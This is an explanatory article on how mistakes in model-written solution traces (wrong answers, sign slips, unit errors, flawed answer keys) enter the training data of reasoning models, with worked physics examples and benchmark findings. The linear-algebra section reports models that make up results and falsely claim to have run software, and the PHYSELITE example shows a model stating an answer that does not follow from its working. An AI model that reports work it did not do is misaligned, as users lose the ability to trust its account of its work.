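# Errors in model-written solutions used to train reasoning models: wrong answers, sign slips and unit mistakes in science and engineering data

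## What is a solution trace, and how does it become training data?

A solution trace, or trace, is a step-by-step solution to a problem, written by a language model and ending in a final answer. Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them in large part on traces from other models, because few people have the time and knowledge to write thousands of full solutions in physics or chemistry. The model that writes the traces is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. Some traces contain mistakes, such as a wrong final answer, a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, or metres where the problem asked for centimetres. Whether the student trains on such a mistake depends on how developers turn the trace into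 a training example.

Someone throws a stone straight up at 10 m/s from a ledge 15 m above the ground. How fast is the stone moving when it reaches the ground, if gravitational acceleration is 10 m/s² and we ignore air resistance? A teacher might write that the height in metres after t seconds is 15 + 10t − 5t². Setting the height to zero gives t² − 2t − 3 = 0, so the stone lands at t = 3 s. Its velocity is then 10 − 10 × 3 = −20 m/s, where the minus sign means downward, so its speed is 20 m/s.

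Those lines are the trace. The dataset also holds an answer key, here "20 m/s", which is the final answer that counts as correct, whoever or whatever produced it. An answer checker is a program or a model that tests whether the trace's final answer matches the answer key. Here both are 20 m/s, so the checker accepts the trace. It does not check the equation for the height or the time of flight.

### From a question to a trained student

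Questions come from people, models, or both. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds public training sets for reasoning models, compared 14 sources of science questions. The two best were physics questions from the forum Stack Exchange and questions that a language model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks. Even when a question already had an answer, the project had a teacher model write a new one.

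A clearly worded physics question may still be unusable if it leaves out a sign convention. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that physicists use two opposite sign conventions for the metric of spacetime, and that the choice can flip the sign of a calculated quantity. Without a stated convention, two correct solutions can reach answers with opposite signs.

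The answer key may come from a textbook, an exam or a model. In the quantum field theory project, Google's Gemini wrote each synthetic problem together with a reference solution, and frontier models graded the pair for quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 then had to solve the problem independently, in one attempt for the easy and medium sets and in at least one of three for the hard set. Of 1,452 easy problems, 1,350 passed the grading, and 1,106 of those also passed the GPT-5 check. Of 1,500 hard problems, 631 passed both. Each answer kept in the dataset is therefore one that two models agree on. Woodward and colleagues treat this agreement as a stand-in for correctness, assuming that two models seldom make the same mistake.

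Next the teacher attempts each question several times. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ, and some succeed where others fail. Sampling several traces and keeping only those the answer checker accepts is called rejection sampling. Woodward and colleagues took five attempts per problem from each of three teachers and kept only the traces that ended in the correct result.

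The last stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the surviving traces token by token. The student here had seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and went through the data five times. Its accuracy on easy problems held back from training rose from 39.4% to 58.4% with traces from the most useful of the three teachers, which was also the weakest at solving the problems itself. On a larger scale, Guha and colleagues also found that a model that scored below DeepSeek-R1 on the target tests was the better teacher. The share of problems a teacher can solve is evidently a poor measure of how useful its traces are.

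### The loss, and what a wrong minus sign does to it

Write $x$ for the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the trace. A student with parameters $\theta$ assigns each token a probability, given the problem and all the tokens before it. The fine-tuning loss for one trace is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

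Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this sum, which means making every token of the trace more probable. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum, averaged over all the traces in the dataset.

The formula does not measure whether a trace is correct. The answer key can affect training only through the earlier filtering step. Suppose a trace gives the height of the stone as 15 − 10t − 5t², as if someone had thrown it downward. The first minus sign is wrong, but the student is trained to predict it exactly as it would have been trained to predict the correct plus sign.

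A wrong sign in a trace may even affect the student model more strongly than a correct one. If the student gives the correct plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the wrong minus sign 0.1, a trace with the correct sign adds −ln 0.9, about 0.11, to the loss, and a trace with the wrong sign adds −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. This is 0.1 for the correct sign and 0.9 for the wrong one, so a training step pushes nine times as hard towards the wrong sign because the student gave it a lower probability.

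Two things temper this. First, a sign is one term among thousands. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, gives average solution lengths of about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 4,900 in science for R1's own fine-tuning data. Second, most of the work after a slip can be correct. The result t = 1 s does follow from 15 − 10t − 5t² = 0, so the student practises valid algebra even though the equation is wrong. Less usefully, it also practises continuing from a wrong line without noticing the error.

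Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the question, the answer key and the checker, but no written trace. The student makes its own attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more probable and the rest less probable. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that DeepSeek based the reward on the final answer and put no constraint on the reasoning. A wrong answer key can therefore mislead both this method and training on written traces, but a teacher's sign slip can enter only through a trace that the student is trained to copy.

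### Sound steps and right answers are separate matters

Chandra and colleagues divide training solutions into those written by people, which developers treat as fully correct; model traces with right answers, whose steps may still be partly flawed; and model traces with wrong answers, which most pipelines discard. It helps to judge a model trace's steps separately from its answer. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations, and the stone on the ledge can illustrate all of them.

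| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | Height 15 + 10t − 5t²; lands at 3 s; velocity 10 − 10 × 3 = −20 m/s. Answer: 20 m/s | The same steps, but the closing line gives the speed as 20 km/h |
| At least one flawed step | Height 15 − 10t − 5t²; lands at 1 s; velocity −10 − 10 × 1 = −20 m/s. Answer: 20 m/s | Correct height and time, but velocity 10 + 10 × 3 = 40 m/s. Answer: 40 m/s |
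| Result of an accurate answer check | Kept | Discarded |

In the flawed trace, the stone goes down instead of up and lands after one second instead of three. It still hits the ground at 20 m/s, because the impact speed depends on the height and the launch speed, not on the direction of the throw. If the problem had asked for the time of flight, the same slip would have produced a wrong answer and the checker would have caught it. Whether an answer check removes a flawed trace therefore depends on both the question and the mistake.

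If the answer key is correct and the checker makes no errors, the check separates the table's columns (right and wrong answers) but not its rows (sound and flawed reasoning). It keeps flawed right-answer traces, which reach the true final answer with at least one false step, along with the sound ones. It discards wrong-answer traces, even when every line but the last would have been a good training target. After reading model traces, Chandra and colleagues likewise conclude that the final answer is not a reliable guide to the reasoning before it.

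Multiple-choice questions can widen the gap, because a guess may pass the check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes about 22,000 science questions for reinforcement learning, all with four to eight options, so a blind guess passes between one time in eight and one time in four. Checkers also make errors, either discarding a right answer (a false rejection) or keeping a wrong one (a false acceptance).

### From self-training to distilled datasets

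Filtering traces by their answers goes back at least to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used the same model as teacher and student. *STaR* gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a solution to every question in a dataset. When the model got a question wrong, it was shown the answer and tried again. The original model was then fine-tuned on the solutions that reached the right answer, and the process was repeated with the improved model until scores stopped rising. The final model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

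Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that solutions leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. They also see it as an advantage that nobody has to check the solutions themselves. The assumption is plausible on average, and the scores fit it, but it does not guarantee that any single trace is sound. Their test problems were arithmetic, common sense and school mathematics, where solutions offer few opportunities for mistakes in units or sign conventions.

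In 2025 the scale increased, and developers began using a separate, stronger model as the teacher. To build the fine-tuning data for R1, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from an intermediate version of the model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. About 200,000 more samples covered tasks such as writing and translation. When fixed rules could not determine whether an answer was right, DeepSeek-V3 judged it against the reference. The sample instructions call for judging the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so for part of the data the filter was meant to check more than the answer. Only 10,124 samples were in science, compared with 395,285 in mathematics.

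DeepSeek then transferred R1's abilities to smaller models, a process known as distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on roughly 800,000 samples curated with R1, and reported that they did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Users could also see R1's long traces, so anyone could collect them.

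Public datasets followed quickly. The OpenThoughts project started with 17,000 examples and expanded to 114,000, of which 4,000 were in science. It checked mathematics solutions by matching answers and code by running unit tests. Its next release, of a million examples, drew on 600,000 verified samples and 200,000 unverified ones. Guha and colleagues left the answer filter out of the following version, which had 1.2 million examples, because none of the filters they tried gave a significant gain.

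Other developers still filter their traces. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system for expert-level science questions, uses a strong judge model to verify the final answer of each trace and discards the failures before fine-tuning. The stated purpose is to keep the student model from inheriting erroneous reasoning, but the check catches only errors that change the answer. A later stage examines the steps as well and drops traces whose reasoning contradicts their output, though a trace can be consistent throughout and still rest on a wrong equation.

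The Chinese company StepFun assembled 871,000 samples for the first stage of fine-tuning its model. About 120,000, or 14%, were in science and engineering, compared with just over 1% in DeepSeek's set. The company's report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes using rejection sampling guided by specialist models for mathematics, and using only unambiguous questions with a single determinable solution for science. Restricting the questions does not itself remove bad traces, but without the restriction an answer checker would have no definite answer to compare against.

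The same rule excludes a good deal of science, since many problems in theoretical physics require a proof or a derivation. Woodward and colleagues worked around this by having their generating model hide a coefficient or an exponent in a known result. The student must still carry out the whole derivation to find the missing number, but it reports only that number, and the checker tests nothing else. This was the most common type of task in their training sets.

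## What do sign, unit and other slips look like, and how common is each?

A gas pushes a piston outwards against a constant pressure of 200 kPa. Its volume grows from 0.010 to 0.025 cubic metres, and it absorbs 5.0 kJ of heat. How much does its internal energy change? The work the gas does is the pressure times the change in volume, 200 kPa × 0.015 m³ = 3.0 kJ, because a kilopascal times a cubic metre is a kilojoule. The heat that does not leave the gas as work stays in it:

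$$\Delta U = Q - W = 5.0 - 3.0 = 2.0\ \text{kJ}$$

Any one of several slips can make the answer wrong. Adding the work instead of subtracting it gives 8.0 kJ. Misreading 200 kPa as 200 Pa gives only 3.0 J of work, and subtracting that 0.003 kJ from the heat leaves about 5.0 kJ. Calculating the work correctly as 3000 J but forgetting that the heat is in kilojoules gives 5.0 − 3000 = −2995.

An accurate answer checker with the key "2.0 kJ" would discard all of these, but some are harder to spot by eye. A loss of 2995 kJ is absurd for a gas that took in 5.0 kJ, whereas 5.0 and 8.0 kJ look like ordinary answers. Flipping the sign of a term changes a sum by twice that term, here by 6.0 kJ. A prefix slip multiplies a quantity by a power of ten, and its effect on the answer depends on how the solution then uses that quantity. In the gas problem, it makes the work negligible in the sum.

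### Where the slips come from

Many sign slips come from mixing two correct conventions. Physics and engineering textbooks usually count work done by the gas as positive and write ΔU = Q − W. Chemistry textbooks usually count work done on the gas as positive and write ΔU = Q + W. If a gas absorbs 5.0 kJ of heat and does 3.0 kJ of work, a physicist would use W = +3.0 kJ, a chemist would use W = −3.0 kJ, and both would get ΔU = 2.0 kJ. Putting the physicist's value into the chemist's formula gives 8.0 kJ. The mistake is hard to see in any single line because the formula and the value are each correct in their own convention.

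The choice of axis works the same way. For the stone thrown up from the ledge, someone who counts downward as positive must write gravity as +10 m/s² and the launch velocity as −10 m/s. If they change only one of the signs, the solution describes a stone thrown downward. The two conventions for the spacetime metric, which Woodward and colleagues warn about, can cause a similar error. In units where the speed of light is 1, the square of a particle's four-momentum equals m² in one convention and −m² in the other.

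Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a sign error by DeepSeek v4 Pro in *PHYRD*, a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical physics. The problem defined a set of quantities that generate rotations and fixed the rule for combining them, under which M₁₂ and M₂₃ combine to give M₁₃. The model answered −M₁₃. Another convention, applied throughout, could have justified the minus sign, but the model had kept the problem's own definitions. Checking a sign like this requires knowing which convention the problem uses.

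Using Celsius instead of kelvin gives a wrong answer in some formulas but not in others. Heating a gas from 20 °C to 40 °C raises its temperature by 20 kelvin, so a formula that uses only the temperature difference works on either scale. A formula that uses the ratio of temperatures needs kelvin. For example, heating an ideal gas at constant volume from 293 K to 313 K raises its pressure by about 7%, but a calculation with the Celsius figures would show the pressure doubling.

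A prefix slip causes a larger error when the formula squares or cubes the quantity. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, prints a solution by Claude Opus 4.6 to a problem about light that knocks electrons out of a material. The fastest electrons move in a circle of radius 18.0 cm in a magnetic field, but the model used 18.0 m. Kinetic energy in this problem depends on the square of the radius, so a factor of 100 in the radius becomes a factor of 10,000 in the energy. The right answer is 2.90 electronvolts. With the wrong radius, the final subtraction gives about −6,400 electronvolts, which is impossible. The model instead wrote 1.3, which is plausible but does not follow from its working.

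Other errors come from misreading the problem. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave 22 problems to five models from 2022 to 2024, three times each, and had experts mark the answers like exam scripts. One problem describes a process with no heat exchange but does not say that it is reversible (free of losses such as friction). All five models treated it as reversible in every attempt, and so used a formula that did not apply. The algebra that follows such an assumption can still be correct. The experts later tried OpenAI's o1-preview on the same problem, and it earned full marks in one of three attempts.

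### What happens in the steps after a slip

Suppose the next part of the gas problem is to find how much heat the gas must give off, at constant volume, to return to its original internal energy. The answer is 2.0 kJ, but a trace with the sign slip will give 8.0 kJ. The gas would then have taken in 5.0 kJ and given out 11.0 kJ (3.0 as work and 8.0 as heat) with no net change in its internal energy, which violates conservation of energy. Yet each line of the trace follows from the one before, and a check that uses the same faulty formula will pass.

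Xu and colleagues document a slip of this kind by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba. In the problem, an ideal gas goes round a cycle, and on one leg the pressure falls in a straight line while the volume doubles from V₀/2 to V₀. The model found the pressure along this leg and the highest temperature correctly. It then needed the heat absorbed per unit of volume, which is

$$\frac{dQ}{dV} = -\frac{6P_0}{V_0}V + \frac{21P_0}{4}$$

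and wrote 27 where 21 belongs. This moved the point where the gas stops absorbing heat and starts releasing it from 7V₀/8 to 9V₀/8, a volume the gas never reaches. It also tripled the total heat for the leg, from 3P₀V₀/8 to 9P₀V₀/8.

The trace contained enough information to reveal the mistake. The leg begins and ends at the same temperature, so the internal energy of the ideal gas does not change overall and the heat must equal the work. The model later calculated the work correctly, as 3P₀V₀/8, but did not resolve the contradiction. GPT-5.2, which graded the steps, gave no credit for the step with the wrong coefficient or the step that used it. Counting wrong steps would therefore give two errors, although the model made only one mistake, in simplifying an expression.

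*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested more systematically whether models repair a slip or build on it. The researchers altered the first few steps of correct solutions to school-level word problems and had 13 models finish them. They tested each kind of alteration on 100 problems and also had each model finish the unaltered versions. A false equation, such as 42 + 14 = 54, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. A change of unit partway through lowered it by about 9 points.

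Models varied widely around these averages. After a false equation, Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, lost 58 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Gemini labelled one planted error a typo and redid the sum. GPT-4o-mini used the false 54 and reached a wrong answer. The strong models' losses from unit changes were a little more even, with GPT-5.2 losing 8 points and Qwen3 235B losing 7. In one problem, the altered solution gave 10,800 seconds in place of 180 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the change and converted back to minutes. In another, GPT-4o-mini left its answer as 9,600 seconds instead of converting it to minutes as the problem required.

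The result for units needs some care because the altered step was usually true. For example, eight jogs of 30 minutes do last 14,400 seconds. The model only had to give the answer in the expected unit, but many of the questions do not name one. As Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, "How long will it take?" leaves the choice open, so a right answer in seconds can count as wrong. The 9-point fall therefore includes both models that confused the units and models that gave the right duration in an unexpected form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the unit changes and was also tested on them, which may have helped its score.

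### How often each kind occurs

Four studies have sorted the errors in physics solutions, but none has one class for sign slips and another for unit slips. Loubet and colleagues have a class for sign slips but not for unit slips, while *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 520 graduate-level problems about the physics of solids and liquids, does the reverse. The other two studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, include both kinds of slip in wider classes.

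| Study | What it counts | Where a sign slip belongs | Where a unit slip belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loubet and colleagues | Half-points lost in expert marking | Inconsistent signs: 25 of 402 on simple problems, 1 of 1,192 on advanced ones | No class; probably numerical errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers from 17 models | Mathematical or logical errors: typically 20–30% | Unit or dimensional errors: under 2% |
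| Xu and colleagues | 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6 | Algebraic or symbolic errors: 18% | Numerical mistakes: 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong parts of multi-part answers from five models | Calculation errors: 84 of 211 when deriving published results | No class; probably calculation errors |

Unit errors look rare in the one study that counts them, at under 2%, but that figure may well be too low. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, itself one of the tested models, to infer the cause of each wrong answer. It could choose "unit or dimensional errors", but a unit mistake could also be counted as "notational inconsistency", which the study defines as misuse of variables or units. The study also mentions many near misses in which unit handling was at fault. The largest class is misuse of physical concepts, which accounts for 66.5% of GPT-4o's errors and 56.3% of DeepSeek-V3's.

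The share of each error type depends heavily on how hard the problems are. In the thermodynamics study, sign errors account for 6% of the half-points lost on simple problems and almost none of those lost on advanced ones. The advanced count excludes GPT-3.5, which gave no meaningful answers to those problems, but excluding it from the simple count too makes little difference (18 of 238 half-points). Of the 1,192 half-points lost on advanced problems, 609 were lost to "context confusion", in which the model loses track of the problem, and 336 to wrong assumptions. A solution that fails at the start has few marks left to lose to a later sign slip, so the low share does not show that the models handle signs better on hard problems. Counting half-points lowers the share further, since a misunderstanding that ruins a whole answer counts many times and a flipped sign perhaps once.

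Olympiad problems show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's sampled failures to misreading the situation, choosing the wrong physical law or misjudging the geometry. Algebraic errors account for 18%, but the sample has only 100 answers, and the share could easily be 11% or 27% in a larger one. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the highest rate of failures confined to the final step, at 7.8%, typically in substituting numbers, handling a sign or simplifying. Weaker models had fewer of these failures because they rarely reached the final step with everything before it correct.

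Difficulty only partly explains how common calculation errors are. The problems in *PHYRD* come from research papers, yet calculation errors make up 40% of the wrong parts when models derive published results. One likely reason is that these problems spell out their premises, so fewer errors come from misreading and more from long algebra. The share also varies by model. Calculation errors are 29 of the 47 wrong parts for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but only 7 of 31 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which more often left out an argument that the question asked for.

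Access to computing tools also changes the share of each error type. On problems with modified physical assumptions, Zhang and colleagues compared the same models with and without tools for symbolic calculation and literature search. Among answers available in both settings, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. The models' time limits also differed between the settings, so the tools may not account for the whole drop. Loubet and colleagues also found fewer numerical errors in models that could run Python code. On the simple problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had that ability, lost 10 half-points to such errors, while the two 2024 models without it lost 70. A teacher model that calculates with code will probably leave fewer arithmetic slips in its traces but about as many wrong assumptions.

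Labelling rules account for some of the remaining differences. One expert might call the error in the gas trace that ends in 8.0 kJ an inconsistent sign, while another might call it a wrong equation, because ΔU = Q + W is wrong when W is the work done by the gas. Loubet and colleagues told their experts to pick the dominant class, and they warn readers not to rely too heavily on the counts. Zhang and colleagues rank conceptual errors above calculation errors, so they count an answer with both as conceptual only. They also label as conceptual an answer in which Qwen3.7-Max treated a sum of frequencies as an energy and left out the conversion factor, which another grader might call a unit error. *PHYSELITE* defines unit conversion errors as numerical mistakes but gives the solution with 18.0 m in place of 18.0 cm as its example of an algebraic error.

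Shares of errors are also a poor guide to how many slips a dataset would contain, because they leave out how often a model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 28.1% of the olympiad problems correctly, so 18% of its failures is about 13% of all its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made 7 calculation errors in 279 parts, or 2.5%, and the rate for GLM-5.2 is about 10%. These rates depend heavily on the problems, and a developer who gives easier questions to a stronger teacher should expect fewer slips. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues sorted only wrong answers, so their figures omit slips in traces that still reached the right answer.

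### Signs in linear algebra

Errors can be counted more cleanly in linear algebra because a program can calculate the exact answer, which doesn't depend on a physical convention. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) gave ten models 660 problems on 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices (grids of numbers), with no access to code. Of the 6,600 answers, 1,156 were wrong. Three rounds of automatic judging located and labelled the first false step in each wrong answer, and these labels agreed with human ones in 92.6% of 593 cases. In 270 of the wrong answers, the first false step was a sign error, meaning it had the right size but the wrong sign.

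Many came from determinants. The determinant is a single number calculated from a square matrix, and the usual method multiplies each entry of the top row by the determinant of a smaller matrix, with alternating signs:

$$\det A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (-1)^{1+j}\, a_{1j} \det A_{1j}$$

Here $a_{1j}$ is the entry in the top row and column $j$, and $A_{1j}$ is the matrix left after removing that row and column. The smaller determinants expand the same way, each with its own alternating signs. The full expansion is a sum of 6 signed products for a 3×3 matrix, 24 for a 4×4 and 120 for a 5×5. A model can get the alternating signs wrong partway through, or write −(−4) as −4.

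| Matrix size | Wrong answers (of 2,200) | Sign errors | Share of wrong answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 33 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 4×4 | 394 | 123 | 31% | 5.6% |
| 5×5 | 662 | 114 | 17% | 5.2% |

Sign errors nearly quadruple from 3×3 to 4×4 and then level off. Their share of the wrong answers drops at 5×5 because models increasingly stop calculating and make up a result, sometimes with a claim to have run software they could not use. Made-up results account for 17% of the failures at 3×3 and 47% at 5×5. The thermodynamics data show the same pattern, but here the number of answers at each size is known, which shows that sign errors had not become rare.

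Sign errors were also spread very unevenly across models. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o) made 221 of the 270, and Google's Gemini made none. Most of these models are no longer near the frontier, and the test bans code, which makes it harder than ordinary use. The kinds of slip are therefore probably a better guide to today's teacher models than the rates are.

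In a follow-up, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) examined the networks' internals at the moment they write a sign. Their opening example is a 4×4 determinant computed by Qwen-2.5-72B. The model wrote one minus where a plus belonged, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. The error of 240 is twice the term with the flipped sign, just as the 6.0 kJ error in the gas problem is twice the work.

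The study covers five open models and two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off which next token is favoured after each layer. The researchers replayed each solution up to the crucial sign and recorded how strongly each layer favoured the sign that the model went on to write. For wrong signs, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. Right signs mostly showed the same pattern, and the same few layers produced both.

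That similarity limits what a simple repair could do. The researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to writing a minus sign, and subtracted it at the layers responsible. In Llama 3.3 70B, this turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs on new integration problems. On determinants, it also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs, so the direction evidently represents minus signs in general, not just wrong ones. In Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, the treatment changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants, even though the layers responsible were just as easy to locate.

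Across all models and tasks, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491. In Qwen, a late layer already pushed towards minus in the base model, before any instruction tuning. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from ordinary mathematical writing, which marks negative numbers with a sign but usually leaves positive ones unmarked. They have not yet tested this against the training text. If teacher models share the preference, their sign slips will not average out over a large dataset as random noise would, and a student model could learn the same preference from the traces.

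## How many errors have been found in science datasets, and how did they get in?

The gas in the previous section takes in 5.0 kJ of heat and does 3.0 kJ of work, so its internal energy rises by 2.0 kJ. A dataset can hold a question, an answer key and one or more traces for a problem like this, and any of them can be wrong. Suppose the key is 8.0 kJ, the result of adding the work instead of subtracting it. The checker then discards every correct trace and keeps those with the same sign error. If the teacher model rarely makes that error, no trace survives and the developer loses one problem, but if it makes the error often, many wrong traces pass the filter and enter the dataset.

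An error in the question is harder to locate. Suppose a scanner misreads the 5.0 kJ of heat as 3.0 kJ, while the answer key stays at 2.0 kJ. A teacher model that solves the printed problem correctly gets 0 kJ, and the checker rejects the trace. A developer who sees only the mismatch cannot tell whether the question, the key or the trace contains the error.

### Flawed questions

People write some flawed questions, and models and templates generate others. For *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) asked about 100 university students for science questions with natural errors and kept 15,808. About 36% contradict themselves, 28% make no sense, 25% lack necessary information and 12% contain a false statement. Because the researchers deliberately collected flawed questions, these shares do not indicate how common such questions are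 in training data.

Tests with faulty questions help show what a teacher model might do when given one. Without any warning, GPT-4 noticed the flaw in 35% of the test questions, and three open models did so in 10 to 14%. When asked directly whether the question had a problem, the four models recognised it in 75 to 95% of cases. The second result overstates their ability, because every test question was faulty and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a deck of 543 and then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 and gave that as the answer. Newer teacher models may do better, but a trace like this looks normal, and it can also pass an answer check if the key is another model's answer.

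People also disagree about which questions are flawed. Two trained annotators judged each of 17,991 submissions. Both called the question unsolvable or ill-posed in 2,610 cases, and in another 13,198, only one did.

Templates bring a different risk. A correct program calculates answers without arithmetic slips, but if a template leaves out a condition, every question made from it can have the same gap. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a benchmark with its own training split, made from 307 question templates and programs that calculate the answers. Its developers removed 779 candidates for faults such as underspecified variables and ambiguous wording, and 324 more after a manual audit.

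### Where wrong keys and traces come from

Scanning a textbook can introduce errors into correct answers. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, took 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks. Their scanning software sometimes read a 3 as a 5 or garbled a formula. They used GPT-4o to find and correct such errors from context, and human experts then removed wrong answers and mismatched pairs. The researchers also translated every problem between English and Chinese, so any wrong answer that remained probably now appears twice.

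Websites are a second source. *General-Reasoner* (2025) built WebInstruct-Verified by going back to the original web pages and keeping only questions with a clearly identifiable human-written answer. It then had a model attempt each question eight times and dropped the question if no attempt matched that answer. This removes many wrong answers, but also some correct answers to very hard questions. A wrong answer stays in the dataset if even one attempt matches it.

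In other datasets, a model writes the reference answers. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compose questions from web documents and add a reference answer when it judged that the document supported one, which it did for 82% of the 2.8 million questions. No human took part, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers may contain "some noise". They also report that 98% of the questions are of high quality, but the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the questions and scored them. *WildSci* (2026) generates multiple-choice questions from published papers and uses a vote among models for quality control, which fails when most of the models make the same mistake.

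Errors enter most directly when developers release traces without checking them. The OpenThoughts project released part of its million examples this way, and Yuan and colleagues attached a response from Llama 3.3 70B to each question. Zheng and colleagues supply traces from reasoning models for their training problems. The best model they tried scored 58.9% on their separate test set. If the training problems are about as hard, roughly four in ten traces would end in a wrong answer unless someone filtered them.

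### The SciKnowEval audit

The most detailed count of wrong answer keys is for SciKnowEval, a set of 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science that Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) built to test models. They generated some questions from papers and textbooks, converted others from scientific databases, and had models reword existing questions and reorder their options. Two experts checked about 5% of the generated questions, and models screened the rest for similar faults.

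Other groups later used the reasoning questions as training data. Zhai and Chen (2026), in *Teach Me After You Learn It*, planned to use them for reinforcement learning but noticed malformed options and questions with no valid answer. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 independently judge whether one of the four options in every item was correct and, if so, which. Zhai and Chen kept an item unchanged if both models chose the option marked correct, and relabelled it if both chose the same other option. If both models found no correct option and derived the same answer, Zhai and Chen replaced the text of the option marked correct with that answer. They dropped items on which the models disagreed.

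| Domain and split | Items | Unchanged | Relabelled | Rewritten | Removed | Changed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, training | 450 | 447 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Chemistry, training | 1,890 | 1,856 | 1 | 4 | 29 | 1.8% |
| Materials, training | 841 | 801 | 1 | 0 | 39 | 4.8% |
| Physics, training | 720 | 524 | 26 | 64 | 106 | 27.2% |
| Physics, test | 80 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 37.5% |

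The share of wrong physics keys is probably between 12.5% and 27.2%, provided the two models seldom made the same mistake. Both models rejected the key in 90 of the 720 training items, or 12.5%. The models disagreed with each other on the other 106 removed items, which bring the total removed to 27.2%. In those 106, the key may have been right and one of the models wrong.

In several physics items, part of the question text had become an answer option, and that option was the key. Another item asks for the density of a hydrogen plasma with 2.4 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre. Multiplying by the mass of a proton gives 4.02 × 10⁻⁸ kg/m³, but the key was 4.02 × 10⁻²⁷, which is missing the factor of 10¹⁹. Zhai and Chen corrected the number but left the key as option A, so a checker that compares only letters would grade a trace the same way before and after the correction.

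In one test item, both the question and the answer key are wrong. The question asks for the magnetic field 1 cm from a straight wire, 2 cm long, with a current of 2 A flowing "perpendicular to the wire", although a current in a wire flows along it. The original key was 80.87 microtesla. The models chose 40.0, which is the field of an infinitely long wire. The field 1 cm from the middle of a 2 cm wire would be about 28 microtesla, so 40.0 is only the closest of the values offered. Zhai and Chen never altered the text of a question, so the error in the current's direction remains.

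Nine people with at least a bachelor's degree, in three groups of three, checked 100 randomly chosen items from the cleaned dataset. The groups judged 100%, 99% and 99% of the answers correct. This is good evidence that the cleaned dataset as a whole is accurate, but weaker evidence that the corrections are right. If the sample was spread evenly over the remaining items, it included about 16 physics items and only two or three items that the audit had changed. It included none of the removed items, so it cannot narrow the range for wrong physics keys.

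The audit changed or removed 7.6% of all test items and 7.0% of all training items, although Zhai and Chen write that it affected the test split far less. In physics, the share was higher in the test split than in the training split. The original labels on the four relabelled physics test items alone would lower the score of a model that always answers correctly by five points. On the cleaned physics test, three of the four training methods they tried on their smaller model scored within 1.2 points of one another.

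The audit does not measure how much the wrong answer keys would have hurt the models, because every model was trained on the cleaned items and none was compared with a model trained on the originals.

### What the makers of released datasets report

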